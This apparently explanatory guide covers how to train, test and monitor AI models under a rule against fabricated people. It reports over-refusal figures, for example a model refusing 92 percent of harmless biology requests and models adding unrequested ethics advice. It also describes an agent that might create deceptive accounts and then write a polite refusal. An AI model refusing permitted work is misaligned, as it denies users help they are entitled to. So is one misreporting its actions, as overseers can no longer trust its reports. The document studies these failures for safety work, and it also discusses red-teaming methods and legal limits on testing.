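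The same sixty words could serve all four requests. The novel and the exercise are fine. The review profile probably belongs to a fake customer, and the comment may be one of forty from invented residents. But the comment could also come from Carol's daughter, helping her mother write to the council, in which case Carol exists. Many users wouldn't mention a purpose, and without one the four requests are identical. OpenAI gave a similar example in the 2024 first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A security company may want phishing emails to train its filters, and a scammer could use the same emails on victims.

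The invented person therefore tells the model almost nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred users who want such a biography means to deceive somebody. Carol appears in honest and dishonest requests alike, so the odds of deception stay at 1 to 99. Now suppose a user adds that the profile mustn't look connected to his other ones, and that 20 percent of deceivers say this but only 0.1 percent of honest users do. The remark multiplies the odds by

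0.20 / 0.001 = 200,

which makes them about 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

The probability of deception at which the model should decline depends on how much harm each mistake does. If helping a deceiver does twenty times as much harm as refusing an honest user, the model should decline once the probability passes 1/21, or about 5 percent. It should write the plain biography and refuse the one with the remark. Training has to teach it to notice such remarks and not to refuse just because Carol is invented.

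### Turn the rule into examples

A developer could put the whole policy in front of every request. *Deliberative alignment*, a method that OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, avoids this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that long policy texts slow the model down, and that it may still miss the relevant instruction. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the procedure, which would work for this rule as follows:

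1. Write a specification for each part of the definition, with examples of what it allows and forbids.
2. Collect requests and mark which part each one might fall under.
3. Put the specification in front of each request, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer.
4. Have another model, which also has the specification, discard answers that break it.
5. Remove the specification and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. It learns to recall the rule without having the text in front of it.

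Published usage policies can supply the specifications. *STAR-1* (2025) used the policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write rules for eight categories of harm. It then matched the rules to 41,000 harmful instructions and generated reasoning and answers for those instructions.

Harmful instructions alone would lead to over-refusal. The remedy is paired prompts, two requests that differ in one relevant fact and need different answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) had a model write such pairs with minimal edits, and forbade it to add urgency or detail to the unsafe version only. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse long or urgent requests. Pairs for this rule might look like this:

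| Part | The model should help | The model should decline |
|---|---|---|
| False reliance | A biography of an invented nurse for a play | The same biography for a clinic's "meet our team" page |
| False crowd | Twenty residents' comments for rehearsing a public meeting | The same comments for sending to the council |
| False witness | An invented food-aid claimant in a labelled sketch | The same woman in what looks like a real news interview |
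| Apparent child | A love scene between characters aged 30 | The same scene with characters aged 15 |

The training set also needs pairs in which a fact changes but the correct answer stays the same. The model should decline to write the twenty comments whether they support or oppose the bypass, and decline to write the last scene whether the user calls the characters real or invented.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how much pairs help. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. Training only on refusals raised the model's refusal rate from 9 to 85 percent on manipulative requests, but also from 2 to 74 percent on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous.

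In a separate comparison, the team added about 5,000 harmless twins of harmful requests to the training data. On new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while correct refusals fell from 91.9 to 87.7 percent. If 10,000 users sent similar requests and 100 of them were deceivers, training on the twins would spare about 2,850 honest users a refusal and help about four more deceivers. That would be worthwhile even if helping a deceiver did twenty times as much harm as refusing an honest user. The experiment covered one topic, mostly with one small model, so developers should expect a change in the same direction elsewhere, but not of the same size.

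The team also found that Qwen, when told to refuse, failed to produce a usable refusal for a fifth of the harmful prompts. A developer who discards those prompts may lose the most difficult cases. When the team tried again repeatedly with stronger instructions, only 0.2 percent still lacked a usable refusal.

### Reward the useful alternative

In the next stage, when a grader scores the model's own answers, ordinary refusal training bases the score on whether the model correctly complied or refused. Yuan and colleagues replaced this at OpenAI with "safe completions", which score each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

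r = h × s.

A user might ask for fifty comments to a council from fifty invented residents. Writing them breaks the rule, so *s* is 0 and the reward is 0 however persuasive they are. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helps, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An offer to write one strong comment in the user's own name might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model learns to make that offer.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Outside reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real user requests related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. Automatic grading showed a small decline in safety on openly malicious requests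 about illicit activity, though the remaining harmful answers tended to be less severe.

The method works better for explosives than for fabricated people. In OpenAI's main example, a question about igniting fireworks, the model can leave out the dangerous numbers and still give a useful answer, but Carol's biography has no such numbers to leave out. The graders score only the request and the final answer, so they have no more information than the model about how the biography will be used. The training requests must therefore state or hint at a use. When a request does neither, the grader should give full marks for writing the biography.

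### Choose between five responses

A model has more options than complying or refusing:

| Response | Example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Write the novel's retired nurse | Requests that break no part of the rule |
| Ask about use | "Where will this profile appear?" | False reliance and false crowd, if the answer would change the response |
| Help with a visible label | Put "AI-generated, not a real person" inside the picture | False witness, and invented models in advertising |
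| Help with the fictional part only | Write the swindler's scene but no ready-to-post dating profile | False reliance, if the user mentions a story |
| Decline and offer something else | One comment in the user's own name | False crowd, and false reliance once the use is clear |

Asking what a request is for is the best response when the request is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Honest users lose only a few seconds by answering. Others may lie, but a false answer is evidence that the user knew what he was doing, which matters if a reviewer later considers closing his account. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what something is for before starting work on it. The training data should also include plenty of requests where the model doesn't ask, because questioning novelists about every character would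 frustrate them.

A label works when the harm comes from mistaking an invented person for a real one. It does little to stop a user who wants to fake many public comments, because the user will delete the "sample comment" label from all fifty before sending them to the council.

Models seldom partly comply with a request unless they are trained to. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested a range of models on requests in categories such as violent crime and specialised advice. They complied fully 17 percent of the time and partly only 4 percent, and 23 percent of the refusals gave no reason. Yet a model that refuses a request will usually agree to a related one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or scripts, that models had sometimes refused. The new versions asked for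 an explanation of the same topic, and the models always answered 263 of them. Similarly, a model that won't write forty fake reviews can explain how review fraud works.

None of the middle courses makes sense for a sexual image of a child. Neither a stated use nor a label removes the risks to real children, and helping with only the fictional part would mean making the picture. OpenAI has seen users try to draw its models into sexual role-play while uploading real abuse material as part of the story. According to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sexual content involving minors is the only kind that OpenAI's rules prohibit outright, and models may not transform such material even when the user supplies it.

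Every training example of such a request should therefore end in a short refusal, whatever story surrounds it, and a response that provides a toned-down version should earn no reward. The matching harmless examples have to be requests that the ban doesn't cover, such as a survivor's statement to the police, a lesson on puberty or a love scene between adults. Without them, the model may learn to avoid any request that mentions both a child and sex.

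### Count both kinds of mistake

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, followed in 2024 with a much larger set that a model had generated. FalseReject added more difficult cases in 2025. Jordan ran all three on six models in August 2026 and found these refusal rates, in percent:

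| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

These models now score nearly the same on XSTest, but they still differ on the newer sets. The table counts only refusals that the model wrote. A separate filter, which retraining the model would not change, blocked another 17.4 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests to Opus 5, so a user would have got no answer to 23.6 percent of them.

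A model with good general scores can also do badly on one subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), researchers sent Claude Opus 4.7 twelve harmless biology requests five times each, and it refused 92 percent of the time. A developer who trains a model on the rule for fabricated people therefore needs a separate set of harmless requests about such people, including swindlers in novels, angry customers in sales exercises and synthetic patients in software tests.

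Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, measured how often models promote harmful political claims and how often they fail to promote harmless ones. They asked 17 models for social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, without saying where the claims came from, and then for posts about uncontroversial facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted 9 percent of the campaign claims and 70 percent of the uncontroversial facts. GPT-5.6 Sol promoted 44 and 95 percent, and Ministral 14B, which barely distinguished between the two, promoted 91 and 96 percent. The test's design would suit the rule well, although it used harmful claims and a crowd of invented people can also do damage with true ones.

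Haiku's 70 percent partly reflects how the researchers scored its answers. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge model counted as weakening the claim. *FalseReject* (2025) scores full help, safe partial help and refusal separately, but counts partial help as a success for both harmful and harmless requests. Partial help should count when someone asks for fifty comments and gets one, but not when a novelist asks for a convincing swindler and gets half a scene with a warning about fraud. On the harmless requests, only full help should count as success.

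### Do models refuse less when nobody real is named?

No published experiment seems to test this directly. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that models sometimes refused to speak as a politician on the ground that he was a "real person". But refusal rates ranged from 23 percent for Rosa Luxemburg to 98 percent for Jörg Haider, although both were real. *PersonaHate* (2026) found that three older models refused hateful requests less often when the speaker was an invented persona, but the targets were real groups.

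*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) comes a little closer, repeating a classic psychology experiment on favouritism between arbitrary groups with a model. When the prompt named the experiment, the model refused 24 percent of the time for groups with real-sounding names and 10 percent of the time for openly fictional ones. When the prompt didn't name it, the model refused 14 percent of the time for the real-sounding groups and 19 percent for the fictional ones. Fiction can evidently make a refusal more or less likely, depending on the rest of the prompt. However, the experiment tested groups, not individuals.

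A paired experiment could answer the question. A team would write 600 requests that break the rule, 200 for each of the three parts about deception, and a harmless twin for each. One request might ask for a customer testimonial for a mattress company's website, and its twin for the same testimonial in a labelled parody. Every request would come in three versions that differ only in the person:

- a public figure whom the model recognises
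- an invented name, with no comment on whether the person exists
- the same invented name, with a statement that the person doesn't exist.

Comparing the public figure with the uncommented name shows the effect of naming a real person. Comparing the two invented versions shows whether saying "she isn't real" gets the model to write something it would otherwise refuse. The team should delete the texts about public figures afterwards and leave out sexual content involving children, since producing it even for a test can be a crime.

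Jordan's data give a rough idea of how many requests this takes. In one check, Haiku 4.5 answered 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit, four times per version. The refusal rates differed by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −10.7 to +6.8. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 42 points between pairs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team needs about

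n = (2.8 × 42 / d)²

pairs. That is 139 for a difference of 10 points and 554 for a difference of 5. With 200 requests per part, the experiment could detect a difference of about 8 points within each part, and with all 600 it could detect one of 5 points overall. Four answers to each version make

1,200 × 3 × 4 = 14,400

conversations per model. Writing more requests is better than repeating the same ones. In Jordan's main experiment on Opus 5, going from one answer per request to ten cut the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6, while going from 10 requests to 60 cut it from 19.4 to 8.7.

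Two models from other companies should score the answers, and people should check a sample. Names should be hidden from the models so that a famous name doesn't sway them. Searching for phrases like "I can't" is an unreliable way to count refusals. Across Jordan's full set of prompts, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers.

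The model can reasonably refuse more often for the public figure, since a fake testimonial from a real actress wrongs her as well as the buyers. But it is a problem if the model writes most of the deceptive testimonials when the customer is invented. If it also refuses the parody whenever the name is real, it has learned to react to names and needs more pairs in which only the use changes.

### When the model runs the persona itself

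An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent asked to promote a mattress might open an account as Carol Finch, upload a portrait, post a review and answer shoppers' questions. Because the agent fills in the account form itself, it no longer has to guess where the biography will go.

The rule can therefore be stricter for agents. Writing Carol's biography is usually fine, but opening an account on a live review site in her name isn't. An agent also shouldn't introduce itself to journalists as June Barton, the invented publicist. It can instead write as the agency's AI assistant and name a person who is responsible.

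Companies already treat this kind of work with caution. When Anthropic introduced computer use for Claude, it added systems to steer it away from posting on social media and registering web domains. Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, still lists creating accounts, sharing content and impersonating people on social platforms as things Claude can do only to a limited extent. Anthropic also tests whether models such as Claude Opus 5 will run influence operations on their own.

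A general limit on accounts and posts is easy to enforce, but it also stops a bakery from scheduling its own announcements and a programmer from filling a private test site with dummy users. It would be better to train on whole tasks, with a label on each step. In one pair of examples, the agent creates twenty accounts, either on the programmer's test site or on a public forum. In another, it either posts from the bakery's only account or has three invented customers reply to the bakery's post. The grader should score what the agent did, since an agent can create the accounts and then write a polite refusal.

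Some agents will discover the deception halfway through a task. An agent told to "post the next update" may open a spreadsheet and find names and passwords for forty accounts, along with a column headed "tone". It should stop posting, tell the user why, list what it has already published and offer to take it down. It shouldn't delete the accounts or write to the forum's owners on its own initiative, because it may have misunderstood, and the spreadsheet could belong to a researcher with approval.

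An operator can avoid much of this by giving each persona to a separate agent, so that no agent opens the spreadsheet. Each agent then has as little information as a model that receives a single request for a biography, and only the company can connect them.

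## Test the rule and watch it in use

A developer can test the rule on fake reviews by asking the model to write some, reading the output and deleting it. Testing the rule on apparent children the same way may be a crime, because if the model fails the test, it will have made an illegal image at the tester's request.

### When the test is the offence

According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records the Home Office minister Lord Hanson telling the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for illegal images they create while testing. Asking only for invented children would not protect a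 tester, since British law covers those too.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also contains the offence of making or possessing CSAM generators, lets ministers remove this obstacle by regulation. The regulations can give a defence to people the Secretary of State has authorised to test whether a tool was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or whether an ordinary tool could produce it. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and ministers could also authorise officials. An earlier version of the clause covered only CSAM. Hanson explained in a letter to another peer that the new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images and advice on grooming.

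The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers do not seem to have made any by early December 2026, so a developer should check whether any are in force before generating anything. The regulations may set fees and conditions for testers and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office reasonably argues that ministers need to be able to change the list of testers quickly, but ministers could also leave out an academic critic or a small developer who can't afford the fee.

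The Act's list of offences for which testers can have a defence omits the new offences on pornography showing sex between relatives and pornography in which an adult pretends to be under 16, though ministers can add them. The list does include creating an intimate image of an adult without consent. This matters because, since 29 June, the same Act has also made it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating such images. A developer has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent that use, but it would struggle to prove this without having tested the tool.

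The Act does not require companies to test. When an MP or peer asked about making tests compulsory, the minister Kanishka Narayan said only that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The United States has no such defence. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford co-wrote a report recommending that Congress create a safe harbour to protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the proposal. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current law does not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing. The article appeared in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok, and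 called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Congress does not seem to have passed a safe harbour since.

The *Anderegg* ruling offers testers little protection. It covers a man who keeps obscene images of invented children at home, but a tester makes them, usually at work. The obscenity statute also has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it covers only possession, and a useful test needs far more than two requests. A tester also can't rule out beforehand that the model will reproduce a real child from its training data. If it does, the stricter law on real victims applies.

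The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that offenders would claim to be testers. Britain addresses this by requiring testers to get permission first, and Congress could do the same. The drawback is that a researcher who notices a fault in a model can't legally investigate it until someone approves.

### What a lawful test can show

Until a defence exists, developers have to rely on substitutes. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends that tests reflect how offenders really misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", but a developer can't fully do both for images of children.

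| Lawful test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off image generation and submit the request | Whether the model or a filter would have declined | What the picture would have looked like if both had failed |
| Test ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of plainly adult people separately | Whether the model has both abilities | Whether it would combine them |
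| Ask the system to judge age in non-sexual portraits | Whether it mistakes young-looking people for adults | Whether it makes the same mistakes with sexual images |
| Compare the training data with lists of known abuse images | Whether listed images are present | Whether unlisted ones are, or what a model trained on clean data can do |

The last test is worth doing even though it is incomplete, because the researcher David Thiel found CSAM in a major training dataset, a finding he discusses in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*. The second test is more informative when the answer is no. A model that can't make a sexual image of anybody has little to combine, but a company that allows pornography of invented adults has to depend on its filters. Developers should get a lawyer's advice on all four tests, because a text request alone can be illegal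 in some countries.

The three parts of the definition about deception are much easier to test, because an unpublished fake testimonial misleads no one. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that anyone who breaks a company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service. An outside researcher who asks for fifty fake comments to see whether the model writes them could therefore lose her account. A company that wants outsiders to find its mistakes should promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

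### Known pictures and new ones

After release, a company can compare pictures with a database of known abuse images. Software turns each picture into a short code, called a hash, and looks for the same or a very similar code among those of the known images. This is fast. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds against a police database of millions of files. But the scan can't detect an abuse image that isn't yet in the database, such as one a generator has just made, whether or not the child in it exists.

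Matching is still useful because much of the misuse that companies report begins with an existing file. Once an analyst has confirmed a new AI image and added its hash, other sites can catch copies. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new British rules that extend matching to more sites, including pornography services.

To find new images, a company needs a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a picture or request is to break a rule. The regulator Ofcom finalised rules on 16 November that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms would also have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM, with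 exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Because classifiers make mistakes, a person should confirm the finding before a platform imposes such a ban.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose users send ten million requests for invented people, and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, are abusive. A classifier catches 95 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It will raise

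10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 true alarms

and

9,990,000 × 0.02 = 199,800 false ones.

The share of alarms that are right is

9,500 / (9,500 + 199,800) ≈ 4.5 percent.

The classifier is decent, but honest requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. To make half the alarms correct without missing more abuse, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

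If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 17,400 hours, or roughly nine people working full time for a year. Refusing every flagged request would be cheaper for the company, but it would turn away 199,800 honest users to stop 9,500 abusive requests. In the earlier example, where helping a deceiver did twenty times as much harm as refusing an honest user, the model should decline once the chance of deception passes about 4.8 percent. After a single alarm the chance is about 4.5 percent, which is too low to justify refusing but high enough to justify asking where the text will appear.

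A company can block sexual images of apparent children on weaker evidence, because a mistaken refusal there does little harm. It should still not report a user to the police based on one alarm.

### Several signals from one account

A company can do much better by looking at accounts. Suppose a million accounts sent those ten million requests, ten each, and 1,000 of the accounts sent all the abusive ones. The company has three signals, each of which picks out 95 percent of abusive accounts and 2 percent of honest ones, and their errors are independent. If the company flagged only the accounts picked out by all three, it would flag about 857 of the 1,000 abusive accounts (0.95³) and about 8 of the 999,000 honest ones (0.02³).

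| Signals required | Abusive accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5 percent |
| Two | 903 | 400 | 69 percent |
| Three | 857 | 8 | 99 percent |

Requiring three signals lets 93 more abusive accounts escape than requiring one, but it spares nearly 20,000 honest ones.

Real signals are never this independent. Ten alarms from the same classifier don't count as ten signals, because a classifier that wrongly flags a crime novelist once will probably do it again. Signals should come from different kinds of evidence, such as the wording of the requests, a payment card that forty accounts share, and a report from a review site that the text appeared there under forty names. Even then, a novelist researching troll farms may set off more than one. If a tenth of the honest accounts that set off the first signal also set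 off the other two, the company would flag 1,998 honest accounts instead of 8, and only 30 percent of its flags would be right. A company should measure this overlap on real accounts before it relies on the table.

An operator can also open five hundred accounts and send one request from each. No single account then has enough history to reveal the pattern, so reviewers can detect him only through links between the accounts.

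Following those links reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep months of requests, compare payment details and connection records, and collect reports of where its users' writing ends up. The critic of a dictatorship who runs four accounts under different names would appear in the results, and the police would ask for the list of his accounts. Ofcom's guidance raises a similar problem for encrypted chats. As Martin reports, it lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms, and Ofcom acknowledges that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

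The company can limit the damage by comparing payment and connection records only after an account has set off a first signal. In the example, this means examining 20,930 accounts and leaving 979,070 alone. The company should delete the results after a fixed period unless a reviewer has found abuse, and tell users that it makes these checks.

### Hotlines, shared warnings and marks

In the United States, a platform that becomes aware of apparent CSAM must report it promptly, but the law doesn't require platforms to search for it, as Pfefferkorn explains in *riana.pfefferkorn's Techdirt Profile*. Many companies search anyway. Congress has a constitutional reason not to require searches, because courts might then treat the companies as government agents and throw out evidence they gathered without a warrant.

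The reports go to NCMEC. A company that suspects the child is invented should still send the report, since it usually can't tell. But if its own records show that the picture was generated from a text prompt, including them in the report may save investigators from searching for a child who doesn't exist.

Nobody runs an equivalent hotline for invented reviewers or residents. A shopper who spots a fake review can complain to the site or the FTC, but the company whose model wrote it may never find out. AI companies could give review sites, newspapers and public agencies a direct way to report suspicious text and ask whether a single account produced it. The companies could answer yes or no without naming the user.

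Companies can also warn each other. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme already lets members share signals about accounts involved in child exploitation. A shared list of invented bylines might have helped with "Michael Harrison", a name that Meta had linked to an Iranian campaign seven months before OpenAI banned the operators. But if one company wrongly flags a novelist and the others copy the flag, she may lose access to every large model at once. Companies should share only what a reviewer has confirmed, and pass on corrections.

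Provenance marks also provide evidence. A generator can attach signed data recording how a file was made, or hide a watermark in the picture itself. Suppliers of generators in the European Union must now mark their output in a machine-readable form. If a site finds such a mark on the portrait of a supposed customer, it has good reason to ask for proof of purchase. The mark shows only that AI made or altered the picture. A real customer may prefer an AI portrait to showing her face, so the site shouldn't treat the mark as proof of fraud.

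A missing mark is even weaker evidence. Taking a screenshot removes the attached data. A hidden watermark often survives that, but someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can usually switch the marking off. Marks will therefore catch careless users much more often than professional ones.

### Ask for proof of a person instead

Detection tries to find invented people among real ones. A personhood credential works the other way round, by letting real people prove that they exist. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and many colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper:

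1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold its credential.
2. It puts a digital credential on her phone.
3. When a website asks, the phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without revealing her name or which credential it is.
4. The phone also produces a code that is always the same on that site but different on every other one.

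The code limits her to one account on the site, and comparing two sites' records doesn't reveal that she uses both. If a council asked for such a proof with each letter about its data centre, an opponent would need to obtain five hundred credentials to add five hundred invented residents.

Someone who fabricates people might buy real people's credentials. If each credential cost a dollar, the student who submitted 7.7 million net neutrality comments would have had to spend $7.7 million, which would surely have stopped him. The broadband industry paid for its fake comments and could afford to rent credentials too. Credentials also don't stop people from claiming false qualifications, since a real man with a credential can still pose as a paediatric nurse. And they would not have stopped the Facebook review trade, where the reviewers were real.

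The main objection concerns privacy. The mathematics can hide a user from websites, but the issuer still has to know who has received a credential, and a government could order a version that allows tracing. People without papers, such as refugees, might not get a credential. The critic with four accounts would be limited to one. Once enough people had credentials, websites might demand them everywhere, which is close to the surveillance society that Schliesser feared from Dennett's proposal.

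Requiring credentials reduces privacy for everyone who wants to speak, whereas detection mainly affects the privacy of people who use AI. A credential requirement would therefore be hard to justify for ordinary conversation. Credentials make most sense when someone is counting responses, as in a public consultation, and even then the agency should accept them from several issuers.

### Signs that the rule is failing

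Complaints from novelists, researchers and survivors are an early sign that the rule blocks too much. But the number of complaints can understate the problem, because many people who get a refusal leave without complaining. A company should also have people outside the safety team judge a random sample of refusals each month. If they would have allowed a third of the requests, the rule or the training needs fixing, even if nobody has complained.

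A fall in abusive requests may also be a sign of failure, because abusers may have moved to open-weight models rather than given up. Many AI-made CSAM images already come from such models, according to Tech Policy Press. The company can compare its figures with outside counts, such as the IWF's. If its figures fall while the outside ones rise, the rule may have reduced abuse of the company's service without reducing the overall harm. The rule may still be worth having, since without it the company would be supplying the images itself, but the company shouldn't claim that children are safer.

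The most misleading measure is the number of complaints from people who appear in the content. That number is always zero for fabricated people, so a company that relied on it could let through every fake customer and report no failures.

### Count losses that nobody reports

The company first needs to know how much its classifier misses, and random checks are a poor way to find out. In the earlier example, the classifier passed about 9.8 million requests, 500 of them abusive, so a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would find about 0.5 abusive requests on average. A better method is for staff to plant a known number of deceptive requests, written as real operators write them, and count how many get through. Planted requests should cover only the parts about deception, for the legal reasons above.

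Counting misses still doesn't measure harm. For that, the company or a regulator has to look at the people who lose:

- **Buyers.** Auditors can estimate how much shoppers spend where invented reviewers are at work. If it is $500,000 a month, the 12 percent loss that Akesson and colleagues found would come to $60,000. If the rule cuts that spending to $200,000, the loss falls to $24,000. The rate comes from an experiment, so auditors should repeat it with the kind of reviews that they find.
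- **People who write to officials.** An agency can contact 400 commenters at random and ask whether they wrote their comments. That gives the share who confirm within about five percentage points. Some real people won't reply, so silence doesn't prove that a commenter is invented.
- **Members of a depicted group.** Researchers can repeat Gilliam's welfare experiment with the videos now in circulation.
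- **Children in danger.** Police can record the hours they spend looking for children who turn out not to exist.

These measures cost more than counting complaints, and a company has little reason to pay for research that may embarrass it. Regulators could require the largest companies to fund the work and give independent researchers the data. The researchers should measure a baseline before the rule takes effect. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether a later fall in losses came from the rule or from something else, such as a review site starting to check purchases.
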